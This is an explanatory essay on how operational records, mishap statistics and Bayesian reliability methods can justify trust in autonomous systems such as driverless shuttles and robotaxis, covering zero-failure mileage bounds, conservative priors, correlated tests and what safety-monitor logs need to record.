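# Operational data as grounds for trusting autonomous systems, and the classes of system that should not be deployed

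## What trusting an autonomous system means and what its record contains

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis, some military drones, and AI agents that write and run software. Before such a system goes into service, someone, such as a regulator, a commander or a company's management, has to allow it, allow it within limits, or refuse it. They never have complete evidence, but if the system has already been running somewhere, they have a record of how it behaved. How much confidence that record can justify depends partly on statistics and partly on how closely the future will resemble the past. For some kinds of system, even the best record anyone could collect may not be enough.

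Suppose a town wants to run a driverless shuttle between its railway station and its hospital. The transport authority has reports from a test track and a few months of driving with an attendant on board. It could ask for more evidence, but in the meantime people would keep travelling to the hospital in ways that have their own risks. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does security and science research for the US government, has published several papers on decisions of this kind. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, Tate (2021) compares such decisions with early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could support. Tate thinks that for the foreseeable future we can either field systems of unknown quality or do without whatever the evidence cannot yet support.

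An authority can license a system with conditions instead of fully approving or refusing it. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) uses the driver's licence as its model. The licensing authority looks at the applicant's age, training, road test and earlier licence history, then permits them to drive certain vehicles on public roads for certain purposes. A car licence, for example, does not cover a bus. The licence means that the authority had enough assurance for the permitted purpose, not that the driver will never crash. The town could likewise license the shuttle for one route in daylight and dry weather, and reconsider when it knows more.

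### What makes a system autonomous

People who work on these systems disagree about how to define "autonomous". The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network of safety engineers, chose not to define the term in its guidance because it assumed that readers can generally recognise an autonomous system. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) defines autonomous systems broadly as systems of software, machines and people that can act with little or no human supervision.

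A finer description is more useful for judging a record. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, another IDA paper, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) describe a system by the decisions it makes in each task. It may set goals, interpret its surroundings, or choose the next action. A dispatcher sends the shuttle to the hospital, so a person sets the overall goal. The shuttle itself classifies the shape by the kerb as a child and chooses to brake rather than steer. It might also decide to let a queue of cars pass before it pulls out, which is a small goal of its own. Even a landmine is autonomous under this definition, since no operator judges whether the thing that stepped on it is a valid target. Porter and colleagues accept that consequence, and point out that a simple pressure mine poses few problems for testers because everyone understands what sets it off.

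A system's degree of autonomy also depends on what people do. A person may take part in each action, watch and step in when necessary, give an order and leave the system to carry it out, or have no role. A driver-assistance regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, distinguishes assistance systems, which support a driver who must keep supervising, from automated driving systems, which must handle every situation reasonably expected in their intended conditions without further input from the driver.

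Porter and colleagues note that tests with a human intervening do not show what the system can do alone, and tests without the human do not show whether the human could intervene. The shuttle's months with an attendant on board are therefore a record of the shuttle and the attendant together. If the attendant braked twice a week, the absence of collisions is partly due to the attendant, and the town should not credit it to a shuttle that will soon run without one.

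### What the record contains

Operational data are records of what a system did in real use, including how much people used it and what went wrong. Exposure is the amount of observed use, measured in miles for the shuttle, flight hours for a drone, or completed tasks for a software agent. A mishap is the harmful event whose frequency someone wants to estimate. Choosing the event takes care, because an operator who counts only collisions will miss any standing passengers who are thrown to the floor when the shuttle brakes.

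The failure rate is the probability of a mishap per unit of exposure. The operator can't observe it directly, but can estimate it as *k/n* after counting *k* mishaps in *n* miles. A shuttle with no collisions in its first week has an estimated rate of zero, though presumably nobody believes its true rate is zero. The number of miles without a mishap needed to show that the rate is low requires a separate calculation, and is often discouragingly large.

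Any such estimate applies to particular operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, tasks and users the system is approved for. In driving, the usual term for these conditions is "operational design domain". If the shuttle's record comes from a flat route in summer, it contains no January miles, and the failure rate in January could be quite different.

Even a well-estimated rate is good or bad only relative to a benchmark, usually the performance of people doing the same work. A United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), these rules require systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. That level is hard to determine from ordinary accident statistics, which cover everybody on the road, including people who are drunk or looking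 at a phone. A system could therefore beat the average driver and still fall short of a competent one. A proposed clarification, which appears alongside GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, treats the competent and careful driver as a general comparator. Manufacturers would have to explain how they determine and apply it, and no single approach would count as better in advance.

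All of this goes into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Tate and colleagues divide such a case into an explicit claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. The claim might be that the shuttle will not hit pedestrians on the hospital route in daylight. Their list of evidence includes operational history in similar conditions, test results, formal proofs about the software and earlier certifications of related claims. The connecting argument deserves the closest reading, because an operator with impeccable records from the summer may still need a reason to think that winter will be similar. Regulators are coming to depend on such arguments. In March 2026 Japan's representative told the UN forum that the draft rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail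 criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is how far people rely on a system, and trustworthiness is how well the system will behave. An advertising campaign could raise the town's trust in its shuttle without changing how the shuttle drives.

Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well, and dependably does nothing undesirable, when people use it correctly. The people who work with the system must also dependably use it correctly, a condition that is easy to forget. Tate's example is a self-driving car that sometimes needs a person to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. People are very bad at this, so the car is not trustworthy, however well its software works.

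People can trust a system more than it deserves, by relying on a bad system or on a good one in conditions it cannot handle. Passengers board the shuttle on an icy morning because it has been fine since spring. The attendant stops watching the road after weeks without incident. Porter and colleagues warn that complacency mostly develops over time, and that a short trial with new operators is unlikely to reveal it. This makes the record harder to interpret, because the long period without incidents that looks like evidence of safety also leads the attendant to stop paying attention.

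People can also reject a good system. Porter and colleagues report that military users leave behind, switch off or ignore many pieces of equipment that official plans require them to use. If the shuttle is a better driver than the townspeople but they drive themselves instead, some of them will be injured unnecessarily. Those injuries will never appear in the shuttle's record, which makes this mistake much harder to notice.

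The same passenger can trust the shuttle too much in fog and too little on a clear day. When asked whether they trust a machine, people commonly answer that it depends. Porter and colleagues therefore want testers to measure trust for each task and condition, and they want designers to aim for reliance that matches the machine's performance rather than simply for more trust.

A system can be trustworthy without anyone being able to show it, which is a problem for the authority. Tate reserves the word "assured" for a system in which the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence to authorise a specified use. How much confidence is enough depends on the risks and benefits. A town's decision about a shuttle should be judged on the evidence the town had, so refusing a good shuttle may be correct, and approving an unexamined one is a bad decision even if the shuttle turns out to be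 safe. Tate also objects to talk of "building in" trust at the design stage. The regulator needs evidence that the shuttle meets the rules, the attendant needs to learn when to step in, and no design choice provides both.

### One shuttle, one design, all shuttles

"The shuttle is safe" may be a claim about one vehicle, about every vehicle of that design, or about driverless shuttles in general. The same record supports these claims to very different degrees.

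A claim about a unit concerns one vehicle with its own tyres, sensors and repair history. Driving licences work at this level, since each person takes the test. The most direct evidence is the vehicle's own record, though a single vehicle seldom builds up much driving experience. One unit can also go wrong while others like it don't. Tate and colleagues imagine on-board monitoring that triggers a recall of a unit when it detects a growing mismatch between the system's decisions and the standard for them.

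A claim about a design covers every copy, including those still in the factory. Regulators call approval of a design type-approval, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out type-approval procedures for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. To support a claim about a design, the manufacturer can pool miles from the whole fleet, and Tate and colleagues expect field data to inform the licensing of units not yet in service. Pooling makes sense because the copies run the same software, but this also means they share its faults. If each vehicle learns from its own experience in service, the copies gradually become different from one another.

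A claim about a system class covers systems that share a function, a design or a kind of possible harm, such as all driverless shuttles, whoever makes them. One manufacturer's good record is weak evidence for such a claim. As Porter and colleagues note, engineers' knowledge of aerodynamics carries over from one aircraft to the next, but two autonomous systems can reach their decisions in completely different ways. Someone who wants to approve the class has to show that its members share whatever made the recorded ones safe. Refusing a class also takes an argument, because one maker's bad shuttle is a reason to refuse the others only if the problem comes from something they all share, such as the number of people a single accident could affect.

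The mileage a company publishes for its fleet bears most directly on the vehicles' design. A passenger who concludes from it that the vehicle at the stop is in good order needs a further premise, as does a minister who concludes that driverless transport is safe.

### Why testing before use leaves gaps

Porter and colleagues conclude that exhaustive testing is infeasible for decision spaces like the shuttle's, so testers have to try some situations on the test track and generalise to the rest. Even if only twenty yes-or-no facts about the shuttle's surroundings mattered, such as whether it is raining or whether there is a cyclist on the left, they would give 2^20 combinations, a little over a million. Real streets have many more relevant facts, most of them come in degrees, and the order of events matters too.

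Generalising works well where engineers understand what causes the outcome. For example, they can fly an aircraft near the edges of its safe range and infer what happens in between. They have no comparable theory for a machine-learning system whose workings are opaque. Porter and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that learned to drive where the edge of the road always coincides with a rise in the ground, such as a kerb. The car may have learned to detect the rise rather than the edge. If so, it will pass every test in that region but drive off a cliff, where the ground doesn't rise. The car processes the cliff in the same way as everything else, but the testers were wrong about what it was responding to.

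The shuttle's surroundings also change. In *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, Tate (2019) observes that drivers near a self-driving car behave according to how they expect it to behave. Traffic may therefore change once the shuttle becomes a familiar sight. Tate suggests treating the environment as an adversary, since a complex setting can mislead sensors or cut off information much as a hostile person would. Nobody can test against every such attack, but developers and operators can gather evidence during both development and operation. Chance and colleagues describe a similar view among some engineers, who hold that the proof needed at the design stage is intractable for complex systems and that some checking has to continue while the system runs. According to UN News, the new UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor and report performance after deployment.

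Operational data add situations that nobody thought to test, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Testers still have to generalise, because ten years of driving in a town without cliffs will not show how a vehicle behaves near one. For this reason, Porter and colleagues want testers to work out how a system reaches its decisions, and think that more testing alone will not provide assurance. Tate similarly asks for instruments that could distinguish a vehicle that failed to see a tree from one that saw it and hit it to avoid something worse. It is uncertain how much of this is possible for a large neural network. Understanding and data can substitute for each other to some extent, so testers who understand less about a system need more data for the same confidence.

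### Lagging and leading indicators

Lagging indicators count actual harm, such as collisions, injuries and deaths. They measure what people care about, but they come too late to help the victims, and with a reasonably safe shuttle they are so rare that a worsening trend could take years to show. Leading indicators are events that should predict harm, such as near misses, hard braking and takeovers by the attendant. These are much more frequent, so they can give an early warning. Similarly, Tate and colleagues argue that in testing, even a minor divergence between what a system did and what it should have done is useful for diagnosis, including when the system passed the test overall. However, a leading indicator is useful only to the extent that it predicts harm, and it can stop doing so. For example, an operator under pressure to reduce hard braking can tune the shuttle to brake more gently,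 which lowers the count but increases the danger to pedestrians. Someone has to compare the indicator with actual injuries to detect this, and a safe shuttle causes very few.

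## How much operation a safety claim requires

The estimate *k/n* is zero for any shuttle without a collision, whether it has run for a week or for ten years, but the ten-year record is better evidence. Statisticians measure how much better by calculating how high the true failure rate could be before such a clean record would be surprising.

### Records with no mishaps

If a mishap has the same probability *p* in every mile, independently of every other mile, the chance of driving one mile without a mishap is 1 − *p*, and the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A shuttle with a mishap rate of one in a thousand miles would complete 100 miles without a mishap about 90% of the time, so 100 clean miles are only weak evidence that the rate is lower. It would complete 3,000 miles without a mishap only about 5% of the time. An authority that has seen 3,000 clean miles can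 therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a thousand.

For any other rate, the authority needs enough miles to make (1 − *p*)^*n* no larger than 0.05. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the zero-failure bound:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. To be 95% confident that fewer than one trip in 10,000 injures a passenger, the town needs about 30,000 trips without an injury. It needs about 46,000 for 99% confidence and about 7,000 for 50%.

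95% confidence means that an unsafe shuttle would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a shuttle that passes has a 95% probability of being safe enough, because that probability also depends on how many unsafe designs are tested. If 99 out of every 100 designs submitted to the authority were slightly too dangerous, about five of them would pass by luck alongside the one good design, and most of the approved shuttles would be too dangerous.

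*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the bound to American roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drove. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill people no more often than that, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Robotaxi fleets have since grown well beyond 100 cars, so they can cover the same 275 million miles sooner.

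Safety claims in aviation require even more operation. A common requirement for critical equipment on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, so the bound is about 3 billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need more than 340 years to accumulate them. An airliner has many critical systems, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the requirement still leaves each one with about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

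### After a death, or to beat human drivers

All of these figures apply only if there have been no deaths. If there has been one, the company has to drive far enough that a car at the human rate would probably have caused more than one. The required distance rises from about 3/*p* to 4.7/*p*, or 435 million miles on the American figures. After two deaths it is 6.3/*p*, or 578 million. Each death adds roughly 150 million miles, assuming the company doesn't change the car in response.

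The company might also want to know the actual death rate, not just an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles. A safer car would have to drive even farther before that many deaths occurred.

A claim that the cars are "20% better than people" is harder again. Suppose it is true, so that the cars cause 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles rather than 1.09. The gap between the deaths we would expect from human drivers and from the cars grows in proportion to the miles driven, but the random variation in the count grows only with their square root. After enough miles, the gap is large enough to be clearly more than luck. If λ is the cars' true rate and *H* is the human rate, the mileage required is

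n = λ × (z / (H − λ))²

where *z* depends on how often the company is willing to be wrong. Setting *z* to 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the cars better to 5%, and gives about 5 billion miles. But a company that stopped there would have only a 50% chance of demonstrating an improvement that really exists. To raise that to 80%, *z* has to be 2.487, and the requirement is over 11 billion miles. The RAND fleet of 100 cars would need 518 years. Because the formula squares the gap, small improvements are especially hard to demonstrate: for cars that are 5% better than people, the answer is 215 billion miles.

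Less serious events are much more frequent, so claims about them need less driving. Kalra and Paddock give these figures, all at 95% confidence:

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than people, with an 80% chance of showing it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

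A company can therefore learn whether its cars crash less often than human drivers long before it learns whether they kill people less often. A lower crash rate is a reason to expect a lower death rate, but it isn't proof, because a car could avoid many minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills someone at high speed.

These calculations also treat the human rate as a known constant. Kalra and Paddock give several reasons to doubt this. One year's deaths are only an estimate of the underlying rate. Many crashes and injuries go unreported, and studies disagree about how many. The human rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. Allowing for this uncertainty would require still more miles. But a regulator that expected the cars to be safer than human drivers might ask only for proof that they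 are not much worse, which could require fewer miles.

### The 1993 arguments

Some safety requirements are so strict that testing a system before it enters service could not show that it meets them. Two papers from 1993 argued this about software, and also examined whether any other kind of evidence could supply what testing cannot.

Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. They derive the probability that it will survive another *t* hours as *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program therefore has even odds of lasting another 1,000. The same observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to give it even odds of lasting another billion. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but needs even odds of a million more must already believe,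 before the test begins, that the program is close to that reliable.

Could that belief come from somewhere other than testing? Littlewood and Strigini go through the main candidates:

- **A good development method.** If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous projects, and we had no earlier opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten leave a one in twelve chance that the next product will fall short. This also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and there is no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.
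- **Finding and fixing faults.** The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so later fixes achieve less. In one command and control system, testers ran the program almost twelve times as long to make its average time between failures less than four times as long. A fix can also introduce a new fault.
- **Mathematical proof.** A proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings. One could prove that the shuttle brakes whenever its software lists a pedestrian ahead, but the pedestrian might not be on the list.

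Littlewood and Strigini think that combining these sources helps only a little. A good method gives the observer a somewhat better starting opinion, and a test without failures improves on it, but the result is still several orders of magnitude short of one in a billion.

In the other 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing one copy would wait over a million years on average to see it fail. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years.

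Butler and Finelli give most attention to redundancy, which works well for hardware. In the software version, three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, then at one run per second the chance of two failing together in a given hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, the chance could be as high as about one in a hundred. Independence is doubtful because some inputs are difficult for every team. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict.

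A cleaner experimental result would not have settled whether the versions fail independently either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, the versions would fail together roughly once in 10 billion hours. But even if the true rate were once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing would probably not include a single joint failure. The engineers would conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about a thousand.

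Software that seldom has to act is an exception. If a program receives one input a month and testers can try ten a second, they can cover an enormous amount of service in a few weeks. An emergency shutdown system at a nuclear plant is closer to this case than most systems are. For a backup safety system at Sizewell B, a British plant, assessors worked with a target of one failure per 10,000 demands. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) estimates that 99% confidence in that target requires between 10,000 and 100,000 tests, which is feasible. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs every second in service, so testing at that rate saves little time. Driving seems to be much more like flight control than an emergency shutdown.

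### What to do when nobody can demonstrate the claim

According to Littlewood and Strigini, owners who cannot show that a system meets its requirement can deploy it with limited confidence that it does, relax the requirement, or not deploy it.

Aviation authorities took the first option for software. In their certification guidance, they asked for good development practice and gave no numerical limit for software errors, because no available method could establish one with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini think this is inconsistent. If an airliner needs a one-in-a-billion limit to be acceptably safe, software failures should count towards it, and good practice doesn't show that the software meets it.

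Relaxing the requirement is often more reasonable than it sounds, since engineers can sometimes make safety depend less on the software. British nuclear guidance did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection. At Sizewell B, the software-based primary system had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands. Combined with the backup's one in 10,000, this gives one in 10 million, again assuming that the two fail independently. A modest requirement can also be reasonable when the alternative is poor. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a moderately dependable surgical robot might reduce risk, since human surgeons make a fair number of mistakes.

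The case for not deploying a computer is strongest when the existing arrangement is already acceptably safe and the computer would only replace part of it. If the computer would add protection, for instance against pilot error, leaving it out also carries a risk, and someone has to compare that risk with the risk of deploying it.

The highest reliability that people can justify claiming for software depends on the system, the evidence they can collect about it, and what engineers know about similar systems. Many readers took the 1993 paper to have set a numerical limit on such claims, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reply in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they set no such limit. They call it absurd to apply one limit to both a nuclear protection system, which may need only a few lines of code, and air traffic control, which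 is a huge network of interacting programs.

The limits of testing also change over time. By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the number of tests mattered less and the quality of the simulator mattered more. But requirements had also become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the use of their argument to defend certification without numbers. They prefer an explicit statement of how little confidence the evidence supports, so that accepting the remaining risk is openly a political decision.

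### Adding what the assessor already believes

The zero-failure bound uses no evidence except the test, so an assessor who has studied the shuttle's design for a year gets the same answer as one who has never seen it. Bayesian inference lets the assessor use knowledge of the design as well. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it on the operational data. The result is a probability that the rate is below the limit, which is what people usually want from a confidence level.

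A prior distribution covers every possible failure rate, but nobody has evidence that detailed, so in practice people choose a mathematically convenient curve. Salako and Zhao compare three such curves, all with an average failure probability of one in 10,000. The prior probability that the system is at least that good is 60% on one curve, 63% on another and 83% on the third. An assessor who knew only the average could gain 23 percentage points of confidence through the choice of curve. That choice can largely determine the conclusion when the data contain no mishaps, though it would hardly matter if they contained hundreds, because the data would then outweigh the prior.

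Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the choice. The assessor states only the beliefs that they can justify, considers every prior distribution consistent with them, and reports the result for the least favourable one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a version for autonomous vehicles in which the assessor states two things:

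- With probability θ, the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal, ε.
- The rate is certainly no lower than some tiny floor, because a tyre can burst however good the software is.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst case puts all of the probability on two rates. When there have been no mishaps, the most pessimistic prior makes the good systems barely good, which puts all of θ at exactly ε. It also makes the bad systems as hard to detect as possible. The bad system most likely to survive a long test is one that only just misses the required limit *p*, so the remaining 1 − θ goes there. The assessor need not believe that only two rates are possible. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the assessor's beliefs are the constraints, and the two-point prior is the most cautious prior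 consistent with them.

After *n* miles without a mishap, the probability that the rate is no higher than *p* is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

provided that *p* is higher than ε. Zhao and colleagues apply this to the American death rate. They suppose that a company aims for cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and that the assessor is 90% confident before any road testing that it has succeeded. The claim to be demonstrated is much weaker, namely that the cars are no worse than people. The cars then need 69 million miles without a death for 95% confidence, rather than 275 million.

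The reduction in miles is easier to understand in terms of odds. A prior confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 95% is odds of 19 to 1, so the driving only has to multiply the odds by 2.1. Under the worst-case prior, each clean mile multiplies them by (1 − ε)/(1 − *p*), and reaching 95% takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure, and one who starts at 10% needs 476 million. An assessor who is already 95% confident needs none. In the 69 million case, most of the safety argument rests on the 90% prior confidence, so that deserves the most scrutiny.

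The method never supports a claim that the cars are safer than ε, however far they drive, because the assessor has given no reason to think they are. Claims only slightly weaker than ε need enormous mileages. A single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, using the same formula and the floor of one death in 10^15 miles that Zhao and colleagues use. This is because the worst-case prior now puts the good cars at the floor, where deaths are so rare that the one on record looks like strong evidence that these cars are not among them. The requirement therefore depends heavily on the floor, which is mostly a guess. With a floor of one in 10^12, it would be about 920 million miles.

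A prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. The least favourable prior for "the rate is below *p*" differs from those for the average rate and for the chance of surviving a given amount of future operation. Zhao and colleagues show that using the wrong prior gives results that are too optimistic, and Salako and Muhammad make the same point for a more general set of problems. An assessor who chose a conservative prior for a claim about the failure rate therefore has to redo the calculation if the authority asks about next year's accidents.

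### Where the prior confidence could come from

A car 100 times safer than a human driver would cause about one death in 9 billion miles. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating this through driving alone would take about 27 billion miles without a death. The assessor's 90% therefore has to come from some understanding of why the car is safe, since ordinary road testing can't provide it.

One possibility, suggested by Zhao and colleagues, is to ask what fraction of comparable systems, verified in comparable ways, proved to have no safety faults after long service. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone with no prior opinion would need eight successes out of eight to reach 90% confidence. Each of those eight systems would need enough service to show that it had met its own goal. If that goal were as strict as this one, each system would need billions of miles, which a young industry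 probably couldn't supply.

Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful about a separate safety subsystem. Machine-learned software drives, while a much simpler program monitors for danger and can stop the vehicle. The simple program needn't use machine learning, so engineers can specify what it should do and check that it does. In the shuttle, it might brake whenever a distance sensor detects a solid object within a set range. If the safety program works, faults in the learned software will mostly cause unnecessary stops rather than deaths.

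This seems right, but a simple program can recognise only a limited range of dangers. A distance sensor can't detect that a child behind a parked van is about to run out, and stopping is itself dangerous on a railway crossing. If engineers give the subsystem learned perception to handle such cases, it may miss the same dangers as the software it is supposed to check. Retraining the driving software also changes which dangerous situations reach the subsystem, as Zhao and colleagues note, so an old estimate of how often the subsystem succeeds may no longer apply.

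Simulation and formal verification of neural networks can add some support, but the assessor must then justify confidence in the simulator or the specification. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry had not collected evidence that would help here, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, a conference version of the autonomous vehicle work by Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), says that how to support strong enough prior beliefs "remains an unsolved problem". Their method works better when requirements are modest. If the goal is one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim is one in 1,000, as might suit a farm vehicle in a fenced field, 90% prior confidence reduces the test from about 3,000 failure-free miles to under 1,000, and either distance is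 easy to drive.

### Constant rates and independent miles

Both the zero-failure bound and the basic theorem assume that the failure rate is constant and that miles are independent, but neither assumption is exactly true of any real vehicle.

The rate changes when a company updates the software, when it sends the vehicle somewhere new, and when winter comes. A fleet with 275 million clean miles across ten software versions doesn't have 275 million miles of evidence about the current one. Zhao and colleagues defend assuming a constant rate as a first approximation if an unchanging safety subsystem prevents most accidents, because changes to the driving software then have less effect on the overall rate. The assumption is much harder to defend without such a subsystem. Butler and Finelli say that a rate that varies during a mission requires more testing, because testers have to estimate it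 separately at each stage.

Independence fails when mishaps come in clusters. If heavy rain blinds the shuttle's sensors, it is in danger for the whole storm, and so is every other shuttle in town. A thousand dry miles are then closer to one observation repeated many times than to a thousand separate tests. Salako and Zhao study this with a model that has one extra parameter, λ, here meaning the probability that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. (They work with tests rather than miles, but the idea is the same.) The chance that a system with failure probability *x* passes *n* tests in a row is

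(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n−1)

When λ equals *x*, the tests are independent and this reduces to (1 − *x*)^*n*. A system that fails once in 10,000 tests would then pass 30,000 in a row about 5% of the time, as the bound requires. If λ is 0.9, the same system would pass them about 74% of the time, and the tester would need roughly ten times as many tests for the same confidence. If λ is 1, it would pass with a probability of 99.99% however many tests there were, so additional tests would add no confidence.

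Even a slight suspicion of such clustering can undermine a long clean record. Salako and Zhao calculate the worst case for an assessor who gives a 5% prior probability to outcomes being positively correlated. The assessor's confidence rises with the first clean tests, much as it would under independence, then peaks and falls towards zero. Even a good system should eventually fail if its failure rate is above zero, so as the clean record grows, it becomes more likely that the tests are too easy or that whoever checks the results is missing failures. Preliminary results suggest that the problem is much smaller if the assessor also gives some probability to the system having no faults, since a fault-free system would also produce an endless clean record.

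In practice, few records are long enough for confidence to fall to zero in this way. But the assessor still has to check whether the miles include difficult conditions and whether someone would have noticed and recorded a mishap, because collecting more miles of the same kind without a mishap can't remove the suspicion.

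## What to record and who can see it

A record may show no mishaps because none happened or because nobody recorded them. Estimating a failure rate also requires more than a complete list of accidents, and companies would often rather keep the other necessary information private.

### What a usable record contains

The first thing to record is exposure, such as miles driven, because it is the denominator of the crash rate. A company that reports 20 crashes may be safer than one that reports five if its vehicles drove ten times as far. The company also has to break down its miles by software version and operating conditions, because a bad update may not show up in the total. Suppose a fleet has ten crashes in 10 million miles, and the newest software accounts for five of the crashes but only one million of the miles. Its crash rate is then nine times that of the older software.

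The log should record the type and severity of each mishap, so that a passenger's bruise and a pedestrian's death aren't counted as equivalent. It should also include near misses and cases where an attendant took over.

Someone other than the system also has to judge whether each action was right. If the shuttle's software fails to detect a pedestrian, its own log will show an empty road and a correct decision to keep going.

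*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a log of this kind for a safety monitor, a program that checks each action the driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. Each entry records one decision by the monitor, rather than one camera frame, and includes the software version, the driving conditions, and the sensor data needed to judge the decision later. The assessor then selects a narrow slice of operation, such as version 5.2 at junctions with traffic lights, on dry city streets in daylight, at 10 to 15 metres per second. If the car speeds up to 15.1 metres per second, the next entry belongs to a different slice.

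Logging this much may not always be possible, but researchers have come close. In a large American trial of connected vehicles, they recorded vehicle data ten times a second alongside video, and analysts later labelled the recordings by road layout, manoeuvre, lighting and weather.

### Was the braking necessary?

When the monitor allows an action and nothing else interferes, the analysts can look at what happened next. Braking changes what happens next, so the analysts have to work out what would have happened without it. A safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary, because the pedestrian might have stopped at the kerb anyway.

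Two entries in an invented log by Salako and Muhammad show how fine these judgements can be. In both, the car is closing on an object at 7.3 metres per second and is about three seconds from contact. In the first, the car is 22.4 metres away and the monitor intervenes. A reconstruction finds that it didn't need to, so this is a false alarm. Two entries later, the car is 20.9 metres away and the monitor lets the car continue. What follows shows that the monitor should have intervened, so this is a missed danger.

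In a simulator, analysts can run the same journey with and without the monitor. On a public road, they have to model the path the vehicle would have taken and perhaps how other people would have responded. If they assume that pedestrians were alert, they will conclude that more of the braking was unnecessary. They should therefore decide in advance what counts as a correct decision, and should not rely on the monitor's own assessment of the danger. Even then, a reconstruction may not show whether the braking was necessary.

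### A log that contains only "failure"

Suppose the log has 50,000 decisions from one slice, and the monitor raised two false alarms and missed two dangers. If the company reports only the total number of failures, the assessor learns that the monitor failed once in every 12,500 decisions, but not how many of the four failures were missed dangers. Although false alarms can also cause injuries, most authorities would worry more about a monitor that had missed four dangers than about one that had raised four false alarms.

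Salako and Muhammad use this log to show what the data look like, and don't calculate a confidence level from it. It would be far too short for the target in their calculations, about one failure in 9 billion decisions. They chose that target as an illustration and didn't derive it from a safety standard.

Salako and Muhammad show that conservative Bayesian inference, even with its least favourable prior, can still give too much confidence to an assessor who has only the total. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor meets the target, wants 95% confidence in a somewhat weaker limit, and believes that neither kind of mistake can be rarer than one in 10^15. While there are no failures, the assessor needs the same number of correct decisions whether or not the log separates the types of failure.

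The results differ once the monitor makes a mistake. About 900 billion decisions without a mistake are enough for 95% confidence in a limit just above the target. A single failure lowers that confidence. Restoring it takes roughly 10 billion more clean decisions if the log records only that a failure occurred, but about 10 trillion if the log identifies the type of failure.

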